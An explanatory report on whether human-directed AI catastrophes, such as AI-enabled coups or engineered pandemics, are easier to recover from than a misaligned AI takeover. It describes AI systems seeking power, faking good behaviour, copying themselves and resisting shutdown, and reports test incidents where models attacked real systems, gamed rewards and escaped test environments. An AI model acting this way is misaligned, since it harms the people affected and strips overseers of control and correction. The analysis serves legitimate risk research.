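# Are human-directed AI catastrophes easier to recover from than a misaligned AI takeover?

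## The argument that people can undo what people have done

An AI system is aligned when it reliably tries to do what the people it answers to intend. Those intentions can be bad, so an aligned system might help a general plan a coup. Researchers work on alignment mainly because they fear a misaligned takeover, in which a capable enough misaligned system gains decisive control over the world and uses it for goals that no human gave it. Aligning AI would reduce this danger, but it might increase the danger of a human-directed catastrophe, in which people deliberately use powerful, obedient AI to kill on a large scale or seize power.

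Some people who accept all this still think alignment is a good exchange, because humans remain in charge after a human-directed catastrophe and people can later undo what other people have done. They argue that tyrants die and their subjects revolt, while people may never get a chance to overthrow an AI that has already taken over. Their claim is about recoverability, the chance that the world returns to a course about as good as the one it lost. Human direction improves that chance only while people outside the ruling group keep some power, and it does little for them once they have none.

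### Why alignment may exchange one risk for another

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a possible dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but the paper uses it for something stronger, close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human in virtually every field). If people build such a system and fail to align it, it may take control, because power and resources help with almost any goal it could have. If they succeed in aligning it, whoever operates it has the same ability to take control.

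The worry about successful alignment comes from earlier work by Simon Friederich, who pointed out in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI by definition tries to do whatever its operators want. A group with a monopoly on one could hold far more power than any current technology provides. If several people have access, any of them could try to subjugate the rest.

Misuse depends on alignment because a would-be dictator needs a system that carries out a plan with many steps as instructed. An unaligned system might do enormous damage, but nobody can rely on it to do what they intended.

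Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think Friederich's argument succeeds on definitions alone. The argument is that a system is always aligned with some person or group and gives no weight to the aims of people outside it. They reply that the group could include every being whose interests count morally, which would leave nobody out. They conclude that the trade-off is contingent on the methods researchers use and on who controls the results.

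Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find the outlook worse in practice than the definitions suggest. One standard alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Another is representation engineering, in which researchers insert patterns into a network's internal activity to make it, say, more honest or less inclined to seek power. Both methods can also be used to make a model more harmful. GPT-4 would refuse harmful requests even from its own designers, but they could overwrite those refusals with a small amount of further training. The safety goal of corrigibility has a similar drawback, because a system that accepts correction from outside will also accept it from a thief or a dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge it likely that some influential techniques raise the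 chance of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter necessarily speculative and examine only a few techniques.

Alignment also comes in degrees. Partial success might prevent a takeover while leaving AI systems too unreliable for people to use for conquest, or it might make a system controllable enough for someone to use it for one terrible act while barely reducing the risk of takeover.

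Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish between static and dynamic alignment, which matters for recovery. A system is statically aligned with a group if its goals match the group's current goals but won't change with them. It is dynamically aligned if its goals continue to match as the group's goals change, perhaps because its underlying goal is to do whatever the group wants at the time. Dynamic alignment allows longer and more sophisticated misuse, since the operator can revise the plan and the system will follow. Static alignment limits this, but it becomes misalignment once people change their minds. Training a model to follow arbitrary instructions seems to produce dynamic alignment, and training it towards a fixed set of preferences seems to produce static alignment, but they leave the question of which kind present methods produce to further research.

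The distinction between dynamic and static alignment can be used to compare risks before a seizure of power, but it also affects what can happen afterwards. Suppose a dictator with a dynamically aligned system has a change of heart, or dies and leaves control to a milder successor. The system would follow the new orders, so reform would still be possible, whereas a statically aligned system would go on enforcing the old ones. Dynamic alignment therefore makes a tyranny easier to dismantle, at least for whoever controls the system, even though it also makes one easier to set up.

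The two dangers also differ in timing. Takeover is most likely while people are building very capable systems without knowing how to align them, and the danger passes if they learn how. Misuse remains possible for as long as obedient systems exist, because operators and their intentions change. After recovering from one human-directed catastrophe, the world would still have systems that people could use to cause another.

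Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect some safety measures to reduce both risks, such as easing competition between developers or requiring outside risk assessments. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) is a harder case, because it gives more people the chance to misuse the model, while keeping the weights private concentrates power in a few companies. They add that alignment could be worth having even if it always increased the risk of misuse, depending on how much it changed each risk. Its value also depends on how bad each catastrophe would be, which depends partly on how long it would last.

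### The argument in four steps

The recoverability argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans survive a human-directed catastrophe.
2. Humans stay in control afterwards, and AI systems do not replace them.
3. Human rule can change. Rulers die, lose wars, quarrel, change their minds or face revolt.
4. So the option of a good future remains, whereas a misaligned takeover closes it.

The premise most open to doubt is premise 1 in the case of a mass-casualty attack and premise 3 in the case of a seizure of power. Premise 2 leaves a good deal unstated, though it looks like the safest of the premises because it seems to follow from the description of the case.

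Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's discussion of the social setting of AI gives some support to the contrast in step 4. They argue that once a sufficiently powerful system with the goal of disempowering humanity is loose, no social arrangement can do much about it. Misuse depends far more on social conditions: people's motives, how many people have access to AGI, what other resources they hold and who is watching them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are writing about how catastrophes begin, but if social arrangements have that much influence over whether people misuse AI, they may also have some influence over whether the misuse lasts.

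On internet forums about AI safety, people often state the argument as advice about the order of decisions. Nobody knows yet whether giving up human control for good would be acceptable. A civilisation that keeps control can consider the question for a million years if it has to and still cede control afterwards, but one that cedes control first may never get the choice back. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) makes a related argument about whether to build superhuman general-purpose AI at all: humanity can always develop such systems later, once it judges them safe enough.

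Ceding control to an AI could be final, most obviously because the AI might refuse to return it. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* gives another reason that applies even to well-behaved AI, which is that people who stop making important decisions gradually lose the ability to make them. This loss is hard to see because human reviewers can sound competent long after they stop being able to do equivalent work themselves. Good performance by the AI makes the problem worse, because fewer failures reveal it and keeping trained humans in reserve starts to look like a waste of money.

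Critics on the same forums doubt that humans in control would get their million years, or even a hundred. Some fear a worse danger of human control than extinction, which is that people with narrow, fanatical values could impose them on everyone and then set up safeguards so that the world never drifts away from them.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) rejects the preference for human control more directly. The essay argues that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, because it could become more virtuous than people, better at hard decisions and much faster at making them. Before the handover, the proposal requires strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. They should also be good at philosophy, be willing to revise their values, and have done well at lower-stakes work such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog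 guesses that a world under ordinary human direction would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on a compromise between reasonable moral views, which in turn would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world. These guesses rest on contested views in ethics.

Someone who shares those views can still agree to wait until the systems pass the tests. The main disagreement is about the downside of waiting. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that short-term efforts to prevent a handover also make a good one less likely ever to happen. If that is right, human control does not preserve every option, because people who have power may never give it up.

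### What an option is worth, and to whom

Economists have precisely defined the value of keeping a choice open, which they call option value. Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, developed one version in 1974 for irreversible decisions such as building on wild land. *Option value an introductory guide* explains a closely related version, using an example from Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment.

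A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, but next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $773, even though the firm gives up this year's sale. So the firm should be willing to pay up to $173 for the option to wait.

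That $173 exists because the future is uncertain, the firm learns something by waiting, and nothing forces it to decide at once. But an option has value only when someone will be able and willing to use it well, and the example takes for granted that the firm will act on what it learns. If the manager is going to build next year whatever the price does, waiting is worth only about $545, which is $55 less than building today.

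The main objection to option-value arguments about the long-run future starts from the same observation. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* disputes the claim that humanity should avoid extinction for now because people can always end civilisation later if the future turns out badly. It argues that the inhabitants of a terrible future are very unlikely to have the motives or the coordination to do that, because if they did, the future would probably not be so terrible. The essay quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who observe that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse choices than people would today. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who objects that the argument secures a good decision only in futures controlled by careful altruists, where it is least needed. Gloor still sees some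 option value, since later generations will know more and will still have some risk to reduce.

This objection only partly carries over to tyranny. Ending a civilisation for moral reasons takes altruism and nearly universal agreement, but self-interest can lead enough people to want a dictatorship ended. Under a terrible ruler, though, people may badly want change and have no way to get it.

A commenter under the essay argues that the argument works best when the person making it is the one whose options stay open, and that humanity as a whole is a very different agent from any single person. This point fits the tyranny case even better. It is a problem for premise 2, because "humans stay in control" is true whether eight billion people share power or one person has all of it. If one person has all of it, a good future is still possible, but only the ruler can choose it. Everyone else is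 outside the group that the AI is aligned with, which is where Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung locate the danger of misuse.

### Lock-in and the conditions for correction

An option can also disappear through lock-in, an event that largely settles some important feature of the long-run future that was open before. This follows a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) calls the best available. Lock-in in this sense is a matter of degree, because there is no sharp line between a small fall in uncertainty and a large one. It also allows for a lot of later change. For example, one superpower's victory over another might shape the far future even if the winner's form of government kept changing for centuries.

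A more natural definition would be a state that nobody can escape. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks this leaves out some of the central cases, in which powerful people shape society a certain way and keep it that way indefinitely because they never change their views, although they could. This is a problem for premise 3. Nothing stops such rulers from changing how they rule, but that alone doesn't help the people living under them. Recovery depends on how likely the rulers are to change. Change would be least likely under a dominant power, one that no rival can challenge militarily or economically, if that power used AI to make its rules permanent.

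So the presence of human rulers does not determine whether recovery is possible. Recovery requires people who want change, knowledge of what is wrong, a means of acting, and time to act before that means disappears.

The people who want change could be the rulers, but they could also be subjects, foreigners or a faction inside the government. They need to know what has gone wrong. A massacre or a coup is hard to miss, but some losses happen slowly. The policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there may be no clear, dramatic moment when people lose their agency. People also need a means of acting, such as a vote, a strike, a court, a rival army or a soldier's refusal to fire. Most of these work because rulers need other people's cooperation, so they weaken if AI can replace those people.

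People must also act in time, which is the easiest condition to overlook. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust, which means putting AI systems where they could take over if they chose, from handing over decisions. Trust can be handed over well before decisions are. In one branch of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, developers hand over trust in about September 2027 and the AIs later take over. For several months in between, chief executives and politicians still debate what to do and give orders that the systems obey, but it is already too late to prevent the takeover. A human plot could follow the same course. If a small group secretly held the loyalty of the AI systems that run an army, constitutional government might appear to work normally until the group used those systems to seize power.

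### A break-even model

How likely must recovery be for the argument to work? A very simple model gives an idea. Let an ordinary human-led future be worth 1. Let a permanent human tyranny be worth *d* and a misaligned takeover *m*, and assume that nobody ever recovers from a takeover. Let *r* be the chance of recovering from the human-directed catastrophe. That catastrophe then has an expected value of *r* × 1 plus (1 − *r*) × *d*, and it is the better of the two outcomes if

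*r* + (1 − *r*)*d* > *m*

Solving for *r* gives a break-even point of (*m* − *d*) / (1 − *d*).

Two examples with invented numbers show how the break-even chance of recovery varies. If a takeover is worth 0.3 and a permanent tyranny 0.1, it is about 22%. If a takeover is worth 0.1 and the tyranny is worse than no future at all, at −0.5, it is 40%. A 40% chance is harder to reach than it sounds, because all four conditions for correction have to hold together. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of recovery would be 41%.

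When *d* is at least as high as *m*, a tyranny that lasts for ever is no worse than a takeover, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether people could recover from the tyranny. Whether *d* is that high is disputed. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that people willing to seize power are probably less moral than average and may be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely of an AI. It is also unclear how far below 1 *m* should be. As Forethought notes, AI systems that had displaced humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own, so calling a takeover bad for the long term means judging that civilisation worse than a human-led one.

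The model compares the two catastrophes as if each had already happened, but a decision about alignment also depends on how likely each one is. Each percentage point of takeover risk that alignment removes gains 1 − *m*, and each point of human-directed risk that it adds loses (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*). With the first set of numbers and an even chance of recovery, alignment breaks even if it adds about 1.6 points of human-directed risk for every point of takeover risk it removes. With no chance of recovery, it breaks even at just under 0.8 points. An even chance of recovery, if it exists, therefore doubles the amount of misuse risk worth accepting.

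The assumption that takeover is final also favours the argument. If the world had a 10% chance of recovering from a takeover, the break-even point in the first illustration would rise from 22% to 30%.

A more serious problem is that *r* and *d* are probably not independent. The cruellest regimes may also be the hardest to remove, which is a version of the extinction essay's objection. Suppose half of all human-directed catastrophes are mild, with *d* at 0.4 and a 90% chance of recovery, and half are severe, with *d* at −0.5 and a 10% chance. Putting the averages of *r* and *d* into the formula values the human-directed outcome at 0.475, well above a takeover worth 0.3. Calculating each half separately and averaging the results gives 0.295, slightly below the takeover.

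The model also leaves out the immediate harm. Recovery does not bring back people killed in an attack or return the years others spent in prison camps. Two catastrophes with the same values of *r* and *d* could differ by a billion deaths. For someone who cares mainly about people alive now, that difference could outweigh everything in the formula.

### Where misuse and misalignment blur

The comparison assumes that we can tell which catastrophe has happened. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, gives a case where that is hard. Bob is considering an AI system that devises business strategy and will decide whether his firm thrives or struggles. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as businesses burn petrol while believing in climate change. Eventually the systems use all the resources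 in the universe to keep a collection of twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful.

This is misalignment because the AI's values won. It is also misuse, because Bob and people like him knowingly chose it, and it may have been an accident from the point of view of the legislators who left the choice to Bob. Grace thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also mention structural risks that are neither misalignment nor misuse, such as armies adopting autonomous weapons because each fears that the other will.

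It can be just as hard to tell who is in control. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a government that approves whatever its AI recommends as being like a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wanted to predict whether the kingdom would invade its neighbour or ban a new religion would do better to study the vizier.

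## Misaligned takeover, the outcome used for comparison

The break-even model assumed that nobody ever recovers from a misaligned takeover. That is plausible for a successful takeover but much less so for a failed attempt. Developers have also already found and partly corrected some limited misbehaviour in real systems. The comparison with human-directed catastrophes depends on distinguishing these cases.

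### Why a completed takeover would be hard to undo

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that if people lost control of a capable AI system with goals of its own, it would work against their efforts to contain it. Most technological disasters are passive. Nuclear contamination, Carlsmith's example, is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

Power helps with almost any goal, so such a system would have a reason to take control. It would also have a reason to stop people from shutting it down or changing its goals, since either would interfere with its current goals. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. For example, training might produce systems that have bad goals but never consider plans that involve seizing power.

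An AI's incentive to take over also depends on how far ahead its goal reaches. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) contrasts two stock-trading systems. One aims to advise, within the next minute, whether to make a particular trade. The other aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. Only the second would gain much from controlling the world for centuries, and Bales thinks it is an open question whether future systems will have goals like that.

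Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. They graded 19 studies of properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible" and the evidence for autonomous replication (a system copying itself without human help) only "speculative", because the two studies they had on replication produced conflicting results. These grades describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger, and cover only models available up to mid-2025, which are well behind today's. Researchers may never be able to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties responsibly, so weak evidence is partly to be expected even if the danger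 is real.

A misaligned AI system would be much harder to correct if it could copy itself. A developer can normally shut down and update a misbehaving model. But MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe a model that fakes good behaviour until it can gain power. By the time anyone finds out, it could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. Carlsmith suggests that removing every copy might require something as extreme as shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers.

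People also could not wait for such a system to die, because digital minds do not age. Forethought suggests that with maintenance and new hardware, they could keep exactly the same values for millions of years.

The last source of leverage is labour, because an AI system would at first need people's cooperation, as human rulers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to mine materials, build factories and make more robots, with industrial output doubling every few years or even months. They also expect humans to help build the first capable general-purpose robots, so the change would start fairly gradually. A system that seized power before robots could replace human workers would still depend on people who could strike or sabotage it, but after that it would no longer need their labour.

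Human rulers could gain some of these advantages by using obedient AI, which can also be numerous, tireless and ageless. A human-directed catastrophe could therefore also outlast ordinary resistance.

### Warnings, failed attempts and shared power

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system seeking power in unintended ways and stop it. Correction could be as easy as a laboratory noticing that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shutting it down. It would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

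Weak systems are the easiest to correct and the most likely to misbehave where people will catch them, so early failures could act as warnings while there is still time to respond. But developers may fix the behaviour without fixing its cause. If they penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems can also predict more accurately which misbehaviour people will catch, so warnings could become rarer even if the problem remains. And some developers may know about the danger and carry on for profit or military advantage. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

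More serious failures could bring a stronger response. If AI systems stole money or seized infrastructure, companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or agree on bans that once seemed out of the question. Similarly, nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States. However, rapid progress would leave less time to learn from each failure. If safer systems are also more expensive or less capable, cautious developers will fall behind reckless ones.

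Whether a takeover attempt succeeds depends on the opposition as well as on the misaligned system. People would have AI of their own to help them. Misaligned systems might also compete with each other, though this rivalry would not necessarily protect humanity. Chimpanzees, for example, are powerless even though no single human institution rules the world.

Suppose that misaligned systems have sought power and caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith roughly estimated a 40% chance that such failures would grow until they permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity, and so a 60% chance that they would stop short of that. Multiplying the 40% by his estimates for the other steps, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. These are one person's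 unstable guesses, and he made the 40% estimate before today's systems existed. Still, they show that someone can take the risk of takeover seriously and also expect people to survive most very large failures.

People might also end up sharing power with a misaligned system, an outcome between correction and defeat. They might be unable to remove the system, or unwilling to accept the losses, perhaps because it controls weapons that would make the conflict ruinous. They might then agree to a compromise or confine the system to a limited domain. Carlsmith does not analyse such arrangements in depth, but he doubts that they would be stable. A system with long-term goals that had already resisted correction would have a reason to keep gaining power, and its continued presence would give it opportunities. Shared power would preserve a means of recovery, but perhaps only for a while. People would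 have to use that time to make the balance more secure, while the system could be making itself less dependent on them.

### Misbehaviour in tests during 2026

Some recent cases show how mild incidents are corrected. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described tests in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

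Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. But after a closer investigation, it concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, that the models had been misaligned in two ways. They had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and they had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The incidents were not attempts at takeover, however. Each run involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the task.

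No watchful human stepped in at the last moment, either. Anthropic found the incidents by reading transcripts afterwards, and the January one went unnoticed for about seven months. One model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real. But when Anthropic reran that episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so its restraint may have been luck. Anthropic also tested its newer monitors and found that those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But some monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

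According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also set new rules for outside testers and added a monitor that can block an attempt to escape a test, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic had begun the search that uncovered its own incidents after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. This is a small example of the feedback that Carlsmith describes, but it has not removed the problem. When Anthropic recreated one scenario in simulation, the worst-behaved model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time.

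Anthropic could correct its models because it still controlled almost everything that mattered. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes between levels of control, and losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Anthropic had lost control of what its models did during a few tests, but it could still decide whether the models ran and how to train their successors. It could also undo some of what a model had learned. In February, it had discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its assigned tasks. Nobody can return a human conspirator to an earlier state of mind, so before a takeover AI may be easier to correct than people are.

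### Comparing completed outcomes

None of this is evidence that people could reverse a completed takeover, just as a failed coup is poor evidence that people could remove a dictator who had taken power. The report should therefore compare completed takeovers with completed human seizures of power, and failed takeovers with failed human attempts.

The usual vocabulary makes this harder. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that definitions of "loss of control" disagree about whether people can regain it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible, while the *International AI Safety Report* describes a loss with no clear way to regain control. The *Playbook* sorts events by how many people they affect, how badly, and how hard they are to interrupt. It calls the mildest events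 "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

These categories are useful for planning, but they could settle the recoverability argument by definition. If "takeover" includes only permanent cases and "coup" includes every case, coups will look easier to reverse. Carlsmith's 40% estimate is for *permanent* disempowerment, so it doesn't measure how often people would recover from an initially successful takeover. A fairer test is to identify who has effective control first, and then ask how long they are likely to keep it.

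An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose people and AI systems each make ten attempts, and eight of each fail. People later reverse one of the two successful human attempts and neither of the successful AI ones. If we count every attempt, the world recovers from 90% of the human cases and 80% of the AI cases. If we count only the successes, it recovers from 50% and 0%. Comparing all the human attempts with only the successful AI takeovers would give a misleading 90% against 0%.

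The extent of control also has to be the same in both cases. Every other country remains free to oppose a general who seizes one country, but the same would be true of an AI system that did so. An AI takeover of the world should therefore be compared with a takeover of the world by a group of people.

### The civilisation that would follow

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that the AI systems behind a takeover would probably build a civilisation of their own rather than leave the universe empty, so the long-term loss depends on how good that civilisation is. Its author, William MacAskill, similarly thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually rebuild civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives about an even chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. Preventing human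 extinction therefore has more effect on who lives here than on whether anyone does.

The value of a takeover in the break-even model, *m*, depends mostly on how good the ruling AI's values are. MacAskill suspects that most people will judge an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one. But anyone who thinks it hopeless to predict whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future needs to explain why they can predict whether AI or human rule would. Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that permanent, unintended disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, though he says he has not thought about that number very much.

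Recoverability is about how well the world goes, so a takeover could in principle be irreversible but do little long-term damage, if the world did well while people stayed powerless. People could also regain control and use it badly.

### What powerless survivors could still choose

A takeover need not kill everyone, and Bales distinguishes three things "disempowerment" could mean for the survivors. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, which they might use to direct human labour or keep people from becoming a threat. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, because they cannot get food and shelter, form relationships or do anything they find meaningful. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

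After an AI takeover, people could still live well but have no say in almost everything that happened afterwards. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep most of Earth and run a flourishing society while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. The AI systems might leave Earth alone out of some minimal concern for people, or because humans had weapons that made conquering it more trouble than it was worth.

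Bales also doubts that powerful AI systems would always need to dominate people. They would need to only if they were capable of controlling humans but still needed human labour or could be harmed by human resistance. Even then, trade might serve them better than force, because fighting is destructive and the humans might have AI allies. If a system kept improving, it might dominate people only until it no longer needed or feared them, and then leave them alone. This is one of the few ways disempowerment might end without a successful revolt.

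A system that wanted every available resource could deprive people of what they needed to live, even if it didn't care what they did. But Bales thinks the most radical outcomes depend on strong assumptions about how capable AI will be and how much it will want, and he considers the existing arguments for them speculative.

How much option value survivors keep depends on what they can still decide. The people on Bales's Earth would have plenty in their own affairs. They could change their government or way of life, as long as the AI systems still tolerated this or were deterred by their weapons. Dominated workers might have some as long as the system needed them. People who could barely feed themselves would have very little.

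People disenfranchised by an AI takeover would have almost no influence over the future of civilisation as a whole. Their position would be like that of people under a sole human ruler. Carlsmith notes that very good futures remain "open" to either kind of ruler, however unlikely the ruler is to choose them. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly say that if a successful revolution against a global totalitarian regime were possible but very unlikely, humanity would keep its "potential" but still lose most of the value it could have expected. Survivors of an AI takeover could know exactly what had gone wrong and want a different future, but have no means of bringing it about.

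## A mass-casualty attack by people using AI

Survivors of a mass-casualty attack would have much that survivors of an AI takeover would lack. Suppose a small group uses AI to help start an engineered pandemic that kills most of humanity. Almost everyone left alive would want the world to recover, and they would know what had gone wrong. The disease would leave buildings, machines and books intact. The attackers would be few and perhaps dead. If any human-directed catastrophe is recoverable, this one should be, provided enough people survive.

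### How many people would have to survive

No pandemic on record has come close to killing everyone. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports that the Spanish flu killed 3–6% of the world's people and the Black Death killed 25–50% of Europeans. Diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas may have killed as much as 90% of the local population. According to a review in Undark (2020), Ord, a philosopher who surveys threats to humanity's future in *The Precipice* (2020), doubts that even a severe pandemic would end civilisation.

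Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 and the risk from engineered ones at 1 in 30. The lower figure is based on how long humanity has survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 2 in a billion. This record is weak evidence about weapons, because natural pathogens evolve to spread and kill their hosts only as far as that helps, while a person might deliberately try to kill everyone. The 1 in 30 estimate is Ord's own judgement, made before today's AI existed.

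Luisa Rodriguez assumes a given number of deaths and asks whether the resulting collapse would drive humanity extinct within about a generation. She doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere if half the world's people died but infrastructure and climate were unharmed, because the remaining four billion should be able to keep food, water and power systems running in some places. Some specialists disagree, because modern supply chains are efficient but fragile. Even if these systems did fail everywhere, she expects leftover supplies to keep some people alive for one to ten years, and tens of millions to survive after that by farming, hunting and gathering. She calls extinction "exceedingly unlikely" in this case.

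She thinks extinction would be "very unlikely" if 90% of people died and infrastructure and the climate were also severely damaged. If 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 survivors, she still thinks it would be "fairly unlikely". Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

One worry is that most people today couldn't feed themselves without modern systems. Rodriguez gives the example of the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 people slowly died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. But between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and she expects that more than 50 million of them would still have the skills and resources to grow their own food after the milder catastrophe.

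Her optimism also depends on survivors living in many separate groups. If each of *n* groups has a probability *q* of dying out, independently of the others, they all die out with probability *q*ⁿ. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The probability of extinction is only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it would be 45%, though Rodriguez doubts that groups that large would each have a 99% chance of dying out.

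Treating each group's survival as independent is reasonable for local droughts but a poor assumption for a pandemic, which can spread from group to group. If there is a 5% chance that one cause kills every group, the probability of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez warns that such correlation would make her calculation too optimistic. She also leaves out the possibility of a second catastrophe. Survivors might avoid each other for fear of infection, which would slow the disease but could leave each group too small to last.

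In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a RAND project he proposed to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. At the outset, the team thought people were too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to kill them all. It concluded that even a nuclear war using every warhead in the world would probably leave survivors, but it judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle to killing everyone would be the communities that isolated themselves.

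Rodriguez is less confident about a population of a few thousand, which she thinks would more likely than not go extinct. The two views are compatible, because Vermeer describes what such a population could do rather than what it probably would do. Neither estimates the probability that an attack would leave so few survivors.

The RAND team also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without humans. A human group can supply the objective, but would find the last requirement very difficult to meet, because it would have to keep pursuing survivors while the society it relied on for food and power fell apart. An AI with its own factories and robots would not have this problem, whether it was misaligned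 or obeying operators who ordered it to kill the survivors. So human-directed attacks are easier to survive mainly because human attackers have limited means, and this advantage shrinks as AI does more of the work.

### Survival without recovery

Ord's existential catastrophes include extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation, and being locked into a terrible form of civilisation. Rodriguez's estimates cover only extinction, and she deliberately leaves out the chance that survivors would stagnate indefinitely or end up in a dystopia they couldn't escape.

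Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish similar outcomes and add that recovery doesn't require restoring today's institutions or technology. Survivors only need to keep, or be able to rebuild, enough capacity for a viable human future. They don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that someone who predicts a permanent catastrophe must explain separately why intervention, survival, adaptation and rebuilding would all fail. Likewise, someone who predicts recovery must explain how survivors would keep or rebuild that capacity, as well as why people would survive.

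In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulate collapse and recovery over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures. A simulated civilisation collapses when it exhausts its resources or a random disaster strikes. After a delay, it recovers some resources and restarts. One scenario begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so the first collapse comes after 240 years. The civilisation is then dormant for a century and restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. If the cycle continues with those values, the civilisation is active for about 38% of the millennium.

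The results depended most on how fast a civilisation uses resources and what share it regains after a collapse. That is mildly encouraging about recovery from pandemics, which use up no oil or metal ore. But Blanco and colleagues chose their recovery values to fit the imagined futures rather than taking them from observation. Civilisation in their model also always restarts after a delay, so the simulation can't show whether real survivors would restart it at all.

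*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that the United States could feasibly start producing enough food without farms before its existing supplies ran out, but with little room for error. This finding is most relevant to an attack on crops. It assumes existing factories, infrastructure and supply chains, and after a pandemic that had killed most of the workforce there might not be enough people to run them. The finding also doesn't carry over to the rest of the world, because the United States is probably among the countries best placed to cope.

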